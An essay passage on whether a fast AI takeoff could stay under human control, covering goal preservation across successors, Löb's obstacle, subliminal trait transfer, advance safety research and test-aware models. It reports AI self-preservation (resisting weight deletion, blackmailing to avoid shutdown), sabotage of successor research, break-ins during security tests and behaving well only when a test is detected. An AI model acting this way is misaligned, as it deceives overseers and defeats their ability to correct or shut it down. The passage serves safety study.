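3. Some of these effects will help the parts that cause them to last or multiply, so the effects will accumulate, much as useful traits do in evolution.
4. The conditions that suit machines are mostly different from the ones people need.

Suppose some automated factories leak a gas that happens to protect their machinery from corrosion. Those factories last longer, the machines copy them more often, and the gas builds up until people cannot breathe, although no machine ever decided to harm them. According to the theory, even an aligned AI would fail to prevent this kind of drift. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts about the theory, says that a machine ecosystem of this kind cannot, even in principle, be made compatible with biological life, and concludes that the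 only safe choice is not to build artificial general intelligence.

In the discussion of Ellen's post, a critic objected that the argument was a plausible scenario, not a strict proof, and that machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the critic was thinking of robots that make plans, while the argument concerns effects that nobody plans or tracks. This reply partly answers the point about the solar system, but it does not make the scenario a proof.

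The weakest step is from the second premise to the conclusion. A control system may miss most of the machines' effects and still catch the ones that would kill people. Human survival depends on conditions such as temperature, breathable air and clean water, which instruments can monitor regardless of what is changing them. In the factory example, measuring the gas would be enough. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, another presentation of the theory, concedes that machines could control temperature and pressure, but argues that they could not control innumerable subtler conditions.

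Some harmful changes would probably occur, but whether they killed anyone would depend on how fast they spread and how fast people or machines corrected them. A harmful design that spread by 1% a year would die out if inspectors removed 5% of it a year, but it would take over if those rates were reversed. Landry and Ellen's argument requires correction to fail in every possible case, and they have no theorem that settles these rates. Their argument also concerns what happens long after machines have stopped needing people, so it has little bearing on whether people could control the takeoff.

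### Networks that nobody built to be provable

Defenders of the impossibility claim can still reasonably reply that a provably safe AI may be possible, but companies are building large neural networks, which they don't choose for ease of proof. No part of such a network comes with a proof that larger proofs could build on. Building a similarly capable system entirely from verified parts would mean starting again with methods that nobody has yet made work at that scale.

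Nobody has a formal definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the problem by treating harm as a single instruction in the program, and Melo and colleagues by assuming that a judge of harm already exists. A real judge would have to account for what happens after the output leaves the computer. The same paragraph about a pesticide might help one reader protect a crop and another poison a well. Developers can train a second network to act as the judge, and existing filters for harmful output work roughly this way. But this guarantees only that the system's output passes the second network's check, and nobody has proved that the second network recognises harm.

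These difficulties come from the size of neural networks, the way developers make them and the lack of a definition of safety, all of which could change. They do not come from the halting problem, because a network with a step limit always halts, and it would be just as hard to prove safe if Turing's theorem were false.

These results therefore don't show that control is impossible in principle. They rule out a perfect test for all programs or all upgrades, but developers don't need one. The weaker claim that control is infeasible with foreseeable methods has partial support, because nobody can now prove that a leading AI system is safe, though control could also rest on tests, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. The theorems don't support the claim that control is unlikely under present competition, because they have no bearing on how companies behave.

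## Whether a system's aims survive in its successors

Suppose developers built a first system with the right aims and had good evidence of this from tests and monitoring. A takeoff would then replace that system many times, with AI doing more and more of the design work. People who think control will fail usually predict that the original aims will disappear during these replacements, however good the first design was.

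### Why an AI might protect its aims

An older argument suggests that a system's aims would survive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasoned that an AI which acts to achieve its aims will normally resist any change to them. If somebody altered a book-loving agent so that it enjoyed burning books, it would later destroy what it now wants to protect, so it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants people to be healthy has reason to build successors that want this too, because they will do more for people's health than it could alone. If each successor kept the original aims in this way, developers would have to get them right only once.

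This argument applies whatever the system's aims are. If training taught a system to make patients report that they feel well, whether or not they do, the system has just as much reason to pass that aim on. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI able to change itself won't necessarily change in ways people would like. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined may not become any kinder. A strong tendency to preserve aims protects good aims from accidents, but it also makes a mistake in the first system's aims much harder to correct.

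The argument also assumes an agent that reasons very well. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the formal results as conditional and limited to idealised agents. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues showed that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present aims. In 2020 Tětek and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. They found that if an agent sometimes fails to pick the best action, as every real system does, modifying itself can make its performance exponentially worse and gradually misalign it.

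*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) offers some evidence on what present models try to preserve. Hao and Ho trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Separate versions of each model learned to identify with their weights (the adjustable numbers in the network), their goal, their preferences, their model family or the running program. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things. Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. Models that identified with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often, but when asked what a second deployment should inherit, they ranked the goal first 46 points more often.

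When Hao and Ho gave such models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. The models made all of these choices in written scenarios, and they might behave differently while doing real research. Still, a model may try to preserve its weights or its family line instead of its aims, and training that never mentions preservation can determine which of these it tries to preserve.

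### Approving a successor more capable than oneself

An AI trying to pass on its aims must also be able to tell whether it has succeeded. It cannot predict everything a more capable successor will do, so it has to rely on more general knowledge, such as what the successor is trying to do and how it reasons.

Researchers call this the tiling problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research project, Abram Demski says a set of properties "tiles" if a predecessor and successor that both have the properties will never modify themselves in ways that remove them. He considers self-trust the main difficulty.

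Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called $T$, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same policy and uses the same $T$. To approve this successor, it has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs, so it still has to show that any action $T$ proves safe really is safe.

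A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step. Let $\Box P$ mean "there is a proof of $P$ in $T$". Then:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

Nobody can use a set of rules to show that its own proofs of a statement $P$ are reliable unless those rules already prove $P$. The proof of this result uses a sentence $S$ that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of $S$, then $P$ is true."

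1. Suppose there is a proof of $S$. Anyone can check that proof using $T$, so $T$ also proves that a proof of $S$ exists. Combining this with $S$ itself gives a proof of $P$. So if there is a proof of $S$, there is a proof of $P$, and $T$ is strong enough to prove this too.
2. By assumption, $T$ proves that if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true.
3. Put together, these steps prove that if there is a proof of $S$, then $P$ is true. But that is exactly what $S$ states, so this is a proof of $S$.
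4. Now that a proof of $S$ exists, $P$ follows.

For the AI, $P$ is the statement that some future action is safe. The AI can prove "if $T$ proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. It would therefore have to find a safety proof itself for each action the successor might ever take. It also cannot add to $T$ a general rule that all proofs are reliable, including proofs that use the rule. The enlarged system would then prove "if $0 = 1$ is provable, then $0 = 1$", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that $0 = 1$.

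The successor may still be safe, but the first AI cannot get the proof that its own policy requires, so it has to stop improving or accept weaker assurance than a proof.

### Ways round the obstacle

The first AI could use stronger rules than its successor by adding to $T$ an axiom that $T$ is reliable, which would let it approve a successor that uses only $T$. But that successor could approve only a system with still weaker rules. An AI that starts with a stack of 100 such axioms loses one at each handover and has none left after 100 handovers. Each system can also prove less than its predecessor, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

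Giving the AI more trust in its successors can cause a different failure. Yudkowsky described an agent that must eventually press a button but can choose the day. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it can put off pressing it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the 2013 paper, suggested that the AI could prove only that its successor never acts without a proof in $T$ and never builds a system without the same restriction. This is a fact about the successor's code, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof. The reader wondered whether this was too restrictive, because no later system could improve its basic logic. That limit seems bearable, since mathematicians have worked with much the same axioms for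 about a century. A bigger problem is that the AI no longer has a proof that the successor's actions are safe, only that the successor follows the same procedure.

In more recent work, the agent judges changes to itself by their expected benefit instead of by proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, an agent will see no advantage in changing how it makes decisions. One assumption is that it knows what the best future choices will be, which no real agent does. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note, relaxes this assumption. If the agent's knowledge is off by at most $\varepsilon$, no self-modification can look better to it by more than $\varepsilon$. This error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the note does not show that it will.

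Developers might also avoid much of the difficulty by never letting the AI rewrite the top level of its learning process. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested that such a system could still become very powerful, and that it might be easier to argue that the system would behave well.

Nobody now approves AI systems by proof. The closest design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Practical systems inspired by it have given up the proofs (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits its own code and uses benchmark scores to judge the result. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to approval by testing, so it gives no reason to expect that systems developers approve this way will lose their aims.

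Testing has a different weakness. A good score now may reveal little about later generations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that coding agents' benchmark scores did not match their potential for further self-improvement. An honesty test might likewise be a poor guide to how honest an agent's successors will remain.

### How small losses add up

The arithmetic of repeated upgrades in Yampolskiy's argument about safety also applies to aims. If each handover independently preserves a system's aims with probability 0.99, they survive $n$ handovers with probability $0.99^n$. That is 0.82 for 20 handovers and 0.37 for 100. For the aims to have a 90% chance of surviving 100 handovers, each handover would have to preserve them about 99.9% of the time.

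A takeoff may need far fewer than 100 handovers. If each one doubled capability, 20 would multiply it by about a million, and with a generation time of three months they would take five years. The figure of 0.82 for 20 handovers is then more relevant than the 0.37 for 100. But larger steps might be riskier, so a developer may gain nothing by making each successor much more capable in order to reduce the number of handovers.

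The handovers are also unlikely to be independent, because the same company would use similar training methods and tests each time. If the 1% is mostly doubt about whether the method works at all, a method that works the first time would probably keep working, and the chance of surviving 100 handovers would be close to 99%. But a method that works while people can follow what the systems do might stop working once people no longer can. Past successes would then be poor evidence about the later handovers, which matter most.

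The calculation also assumes that nobody ever repairs a loss. Suppose that whenever a system has lost its aims, there is some chance that people notice and restore them at the next handover. The chance that the aims are intact is then:

| Chance of repair at each handover | After 20 handovers | After 100 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 83% | 57% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

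Even a 10% chance of repair keeps the figure above 90% however long the process continues, so the bleak result depends less on how often handovers fail than on whether people can still correct the failures. Omohundro's argument suggests that correction would get harder, since a capable system with the wrong aims would try to keep them. If one failure puts a system beyond correction, the chance of repair falls to zero from then on. Without the premise that some failures cannot be undone, the compounding argument adds little.

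Aims can also change gradually. Suppose a developer rejects any successor that differs from the previous system by more than 2% on some measure of conduct. If every successor differs by 1% in the same direction, all of them pass, and the total change has no limit. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving models, therefore compares each version with the first one. The developer would then reject the third successor, which differs from the first system by 3%. This works only if the measure captures what matters, even in much more capable systems. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can lead to errors that accumulate from round to round.

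Developers could train every successor on the same human-written account of the intended aims, rather than have each one learn them from its predecessor. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies' models should behave, could serve as that account. But models also learn from material that earlier models wrote, and they can pick up more from it than its visible content.

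### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the basic experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction or any text about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

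In the number experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the teacher's answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot make the student less like the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. Because the same weights affect both the preference for owls and the number lists, a student that learns to copy the lists can also pick up the preference.

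The effect is weaker and less reliable than this may suggest. It mostly requires teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that it worked in only one of four models when researchers gave the teacher its preference through an instruction, and that it failed for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it also depends on context. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the standard opening instruction matched the one used in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the untrained model's 9%.

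Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. When they trained all the weights, as companies do for their main models, the effect disappeared. Feng and colleagues dispute that it is only a quirk of LoRA. In their tests with a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully trained student did so only 3% of the time. But more distinct examples strengthened the effect. Full training needed far more data than a small add-on did, and large AI companies have far more data. These figures come from the training settings that produced the strongest effect, so they show what can happen more than what usually happens.

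Other experiments used traits closer to alignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used teachers that researchers had misaligned by training them on medical or financial tasks. The misalignment passed to students even after another AI model filtered the teachers' answers. The effect was strongest when a model from the teacher's own family had written the training material, but it was still substantial when a model from another family had. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that small models picked up their teachers' value preferences from ordinary task data with no opinion questions.

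All of these experiments cover a single handover. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten in a row in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the first model had generated. They repeated this step, using each new student as the next teacher. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the original teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The first-generation student mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

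If every handover had lost as much as the first, only about 0.3% would have been left after ten. Far more survived because the losses became smaller. Each student kept on average 86% of its predecessor's rate from the first to the fifth generation, and 93% from the fifth to the tenth. The result is still discouraging, because an unwanted trait lasted through ten rounds of filtering, and a trait that developers wanted to keep would have lost most of its effect on behaviour.

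The trait could also be present without showing. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the trait. Their internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction on all 20 test questions. When the researchers added a tenth-generation student's internal shift to an untrained model, that model mentioned owls in about a fifth of its answers, even without the opening instruction.

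Vo and colleagues studied one harmless trait in a fairly small model, using a LoRA add-on. They chose two of their three chains because the teachers' answers passed the filter unusually often. They also knew which trait to look for and needed the original teachers to build their main internal measurement. In the closest earlier study, Roe and colleagues followed seven traits through repeated training and found that most faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which developers would probably notice.

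These experiments show that developers cannot rely on reading and filtering the data that one generation writes for the next, though they don't establish that a takeoff would corrupt a good system's aims. Using data from an unrelated model would block much of the transfer, but the experiments with misaligned teachers suggest not all of it.

### Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

If passing on aims is hard, an AI might prefer not to build a more capable successor. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. The successor may have different aims, and it will be better at achieving them.

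Salib expects AI to find alignment about as hard as people do. An AI could give its successor the same training goal, but the aims a system learns often differ from the goal its developers set. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect all of them. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded for making paper clips and learns to value bending metal. Its successor, trained with the same reward, discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor earns more reward, but the first AI would see it as a rival for the metal.

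Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. Salib considers recognising the danger the easiest, because most people can do it, and alignment the hardest, because nobody has managed it. An AI would therefore understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment first. AIs might cooperate to stop people from building anything more capable, for instance by adding bugs to the code.

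In that last possibility, the AI's refusal doesn't mean its developers control it, because an AI that sabotages research to protect its own aims is already acting against them, even if the result happens to be safer. The danger remains even if the AI solves alignment, because it would align its successor with its own aims, which may not be people's.

Critics also point out that many improvements carry little risk for the AI. It could become much more capable without new aims by running on faster chips, working with more copies of itself or building better tools. Salib replies that copies may compete with each other, that even a large gain in speed could change the AI's priorities, and that the safest improvements are probably not the ones that transform capability. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may prefer a successor that shares some of its aims to one that shares none.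 It may not even see replacement as a loss. In Hao and Ho's experiments, models that identified with their goal approved their own shutdown in 95% of answers when an identical deployment would take over, compared with 47% for untrained models.

Selection works against Salib's prediction too. If some AIs refuse to improve themselves and others don't care what their successors value, the second group will produce the next generation. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, and sees a serious danger in narrow systems that improve AI without awareness of their own aims.

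So far developers, not AIs, decide whether to build a successor. Agents already do much of the engineering for their successors at Anthropic, and METR's assessment in October 2026 found that progress there was speeding up. This doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction concerns AIs that can improve themselves and have firm aims of their own. But if a model refused to work on its successor, the company would probably treat the refusal as a fault and retrain the model, or give the job to another one.

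## Whether safety research can be done in advance

People can fix a faulty model by retraining it, as long as they find the fault in time and the model can't stop them. The main reply to the argument that nobody could control a takeoff is that, while mistakes are still easy to fix, people can learn most of what they will need later.

### The case for starting now

A takeoff would probably start from neural networks trained much like today's, because companies expect to automate AI research by improving the models they already sell. A method that makes today's networks more honest therefore has a fair chance of working on their successors.

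Weaker models are also likely to reveal faults before those faults can do much damage, since a model that tends to deceive people will probably try to do so before it can do it well. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in a fictional business, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training. Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the new training, never resorted to blackmail in the same tests.

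Developers can repeat this cycle with every generation. By the time a takeoff starts, they might have methods that have worked on many models, each more capable than the last. They would need only good evidence about the next system, rather than a theory of all possible minds, because that system would differ only somewhat from the one they had just studied.

Some of the work can't be finished in advance, however:

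| Work | What people can do now | What needs systems that don't exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Find out which training improves conduct beyond the cases it covers | Find out whether it still works on far more capable models |
| Reading a model's internals | Build detectors for deceit and try them on models with known faults | Check them on models that think in ways people don't recognise |
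| Tests | Make tests realistic and measure how often models see through them | See what a system does when it really could take over |
| Security | Protect model weights, limit what agents can reach, store old models safely | Find out whether the defences stop an attacker better than any person |
| Rules for stopping | Decide which results halt training and who has the authority | Find out whether the limits were in the right place |

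Security and stopping rules depend least on what future systems will be like. A company can put a copy of a model's weights in a vault, or give an outside body the power to halt a training run, without any scientific breakthrough.

Research on reading a model's internals is harder to do far in advance. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks in favour of problems on which it can measure progress now (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The shift by these two leading teams is sensible if present models need the help, but a full understanding would probably have carried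 over to later generations better than a detector built for one model.

Some early safety research may also bring the takeoff closer. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that most research that helps people direct an AI probably also helps them build more capable ones.

### The first attempt that counts

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the best-known objection to relying on advance research. They write that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Before, AI is too weak to take over, so people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. After, it is strong enough, and a bad enough mistake kills everyone. The argument has five premises:

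1. At some point there will be AI, in one system or many, that could take over if it tried.
2. Until then, people can test their safety methods only on AI that could not.
3. The two situations differ in ways that affect how the AI behaves.
4. A method that has worked only in the safer situation will probably fail in the dangerous one.
5. Nobody will be able to correct that failure.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) defends the third premise with an analogy. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because even if the person is the same in both cases, they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Likewise, an AI that reasons well but can't yet take over has a reason to behave, whatever its aims.

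His example for the fourth premise is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, an excellent grasp of the physics and vacuum chambers for testing equipment, but none of its tests on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

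Yudkowsky claims that people won't learn enough from experiments on weaker AI. Critics often take him to mean that such experiments teach nothing, but he rejects this reading and says that NASA would have failed much sooner without its earlier experience. The dispute is therefore about how much learning is enough, which examples of failure can't settle.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that having only one attempt is not alarming in itself. People who drink from a new bottle of water get only one attempt at not being poisoned, but they don't worry because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at something very difficult the first time. They prepared for the Moon landing by practising in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed almost the whole mission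 and flew to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

Yudkowsky's own examples include successes. He uses the Viking 1 lander to show how a recovery plan can fail, but the lander had landed safely on Mars and worked there for six years before the plan failed. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) complains that the book covers reactor and spacecraft accidents but leaves out all the reactors that worked and the crews that came home.

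There are two good answers to these replies. First, an AI might behave differently in a rehearsal, whereas the Moon did not when NASA was rehearsing. Second, space engineers start from a design that should work according to well-understood physics. Yudkowsky imagines asking them to use the same careful procedures to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing. They would refuse, because nobody knows what a working design would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model.

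This point about understanding is the strongest part of the case, but it describes what people know today. Advance research aims partly to improve knowledge of neural networks, which would weaken the point. Soares expects that experiments alone won't be enough and that, for at least some parts of the design, people will have to rely on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, shares part of this worry. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that alignment could still be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that there has been little evidence to rule this out. Apollo succeeded, so a problem that hard would not be hopeless, but it would require years of organised effort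 before the attempt.

### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

Barak's main reply is that there will be no clear before and after. AI has improved continuously, if exponentially, and its abilities are uneven, so different skills will pass human level at different times. Developers will pass through many stages between models that leak private data and models that could kill everyone, using AI to improve their defences as they go.

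Barak illustrates this with an AI called Bob, who starts as an intern, becomes a manager, then runs a town, a province and finally a country. The book's story requires Bob to hide his real intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see larger and larger failures. They might explain these away, but then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

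Yudkowsky answers that the Mars Observer also travelled to Mars continuously. However small the steps, at some point people rely for the first time on an AI that could take over if it wanted to. A critic in the discussion of Barak's review made this more precise with two levels of capability:

- Above level $X$, a misaligned AI can hide its intentions reliably.
- Above level $Y$, AI can take over.

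If $X$ is higher than $Y$, people can catch misaligned systems at every stage before takeover becomes possible, and Barak is right. If $X$ is far below $Y$, people can study deceptive systems only while those systems are bad at deception, and then get reassuring results for several generations. If $Y$ were 32 times $X$ and each generation doubled capability, this would last about five generations.

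Nobody knows where $X$ or $Y$ is, but both depend partly on what people build. A misaligned model that can fool anyone who reads its answers may not fool a detector that reads its internal activity, so better detectors raise $X$. Better defences against AI attacks raise $Y$, which helps people survive but also lengthens the period in which test results could mislead. A model that can hide its aims may still act early. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, and it doesn't care whether its successors succeed, it may try to take over with only a 10% chance of success. Most such attempts would fail and serve as warnings. Models that share aims with their successors have more reason to wait.

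Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee small steps between the systems people test. Barak cites METR's measurements that the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples each year. If a new model comes out every six months, each one can handle tasks about twice as long as the last. If progress became ten times as fast and models still came out every six months, each would be five years of progress ahead of the last at today's rate, and task length would grow by a factor of $4^5 = 1{,}024$. Progress would still be smooth, but a developer who had studied only finished models would know very little about the next one.

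Developers could shrink the steps by testing more often, including while a model is still in training, as Anthropic first did with the Claude 4 family. But to keep each step to a doubling at that pace of progress, they would have to study a new system every 18 days. In a fast takeoff, they would therefore have to pause development to get both small steps and plenty of time to study each one. Barak's argument works best if progress stays near its present pace, which by definition it may not do during a takeoff.

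Sudden jumps in ability are possible in narrower fields. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and passed the best human players within a day or so. Tests of an early version would have given little idea of how the finished one played. General AI models haven't advanced that abruptly, and no one seems to have systematically measured how much their alignment changes from one generation to the next.

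Events in 2026 support Barak's expectation that failures come early, but they also show that early warnings may not be enough. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's account, blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, which are motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had found both faults in advance, as the case for early research predicts, and had described them in its reports on earlier models, but it had not fixed them before the break-ins.

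One critic of Barak proposed that developers move on to more capable systems only once present models almost never fail safety tests within their abilities. Such models would never, for example, delete a whole codebase by mistake or lie in their written reasoning. Passing would not prove that the methods work on a system that could take over. But if developers can't meet this standard with the models they understand best, they have little reason to expect better results later.

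### How far alignment training carries

Whether advance research is useful depends on whether training an AI in one situation changes how it behaves in others. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are among the best evidence that it can. In their tests, an AI agent has a strong goal and a chance to advance it through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In one test, the agent learns from emails that its company is about to wipe it and that the man responsible is having an affair.

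Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible for the misconduct. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, in which the AI used no tools. In situations that the training didn't cover, the models seem to have behaved like the AIs in the text they first learned from, including science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

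They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
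| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice set worked as well as the best of the other sets, with about 1/28 as much text. It was also the least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without this step, misconduct rose to 19%.

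Training on close copies of the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Developers who relied on this training would have lost a useful warning and gained little safety. The model that learned from the advice did best on the broader audit.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through a later round of training by reward, but that round used only exercises meant to make the model harmless. In a takeoff, most training would reward success at research, which could push a model's conduct in a different direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

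These results show that good conduct can spread from one kind of situation to another, but not that it would spread from a weak model to a much stronger one, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements in every later model that got the training, but have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow.

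*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a little evidence on whether safety methods carry over to larger models. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for an ordinary increase in model size. But every fault already had a public test, so the experiment doesn't cover faults that first appear in the larger model.

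Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and reported which ones generalised best. Their most obvious approach also generalised badly. Together, these findings suggest that training can generalise well, but that developers have to check each time whether it did, which requires tests they can trust.

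### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which looked for this awareness in transcripts and in the model's internal activity. In about 1% of transcripts, the model's output stated that it might be in a test. Probes, which are simple programs that look for a particular pattern in a network's internal activity, detected awareness of a test in 29%, so anyone who read only the output would have missed nearly all of these cases.

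To test whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern. Misconduct rose modestly, and the model became more willing to follow harmful instructions from the people who set it up. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a larger effect in one test, where its misconduct rose from 0% to 8% when Lindsey's team subtracted the pattern from its internal activity. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the Sonnet work to argue for simple methods, because subtracting the pattern had worked better than more complicated methods.

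A rough calculation shows when recognition becomes a serious problem. Suppose a model misbehaves at some true rate, except when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share $p$ of tests. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-p) \times \text{true rate}$$

If the true rate is 10% and $p$ is 29%, the tests show 7.1%, which is misleading but still too high for anyone to call the model safe. If $p$ rises to 99%, the tests show 0.1%. In practice the error could be worse at any given $p$, because the most dramatic scenarios, designed to reveal the most dangerous behaviour, are probably the easiest to recognise.

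Models may well get better at recognising tests. Lermen cites a study of openly available models in which awareness of tests rose predictably with model size. In another study, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A third study found that reasoning models gave more unsafe answers, rather than safer ones, when they believed they were in a test.

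The probe results give some support to advance research, because a tool built on existing models revealed something that the model's own words did not. But developers can't assume that such tools will keep working. Monitoring the chain of thought, for example, became less useful from one generation of models to the next. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers noticed the decline because they were measuring it.

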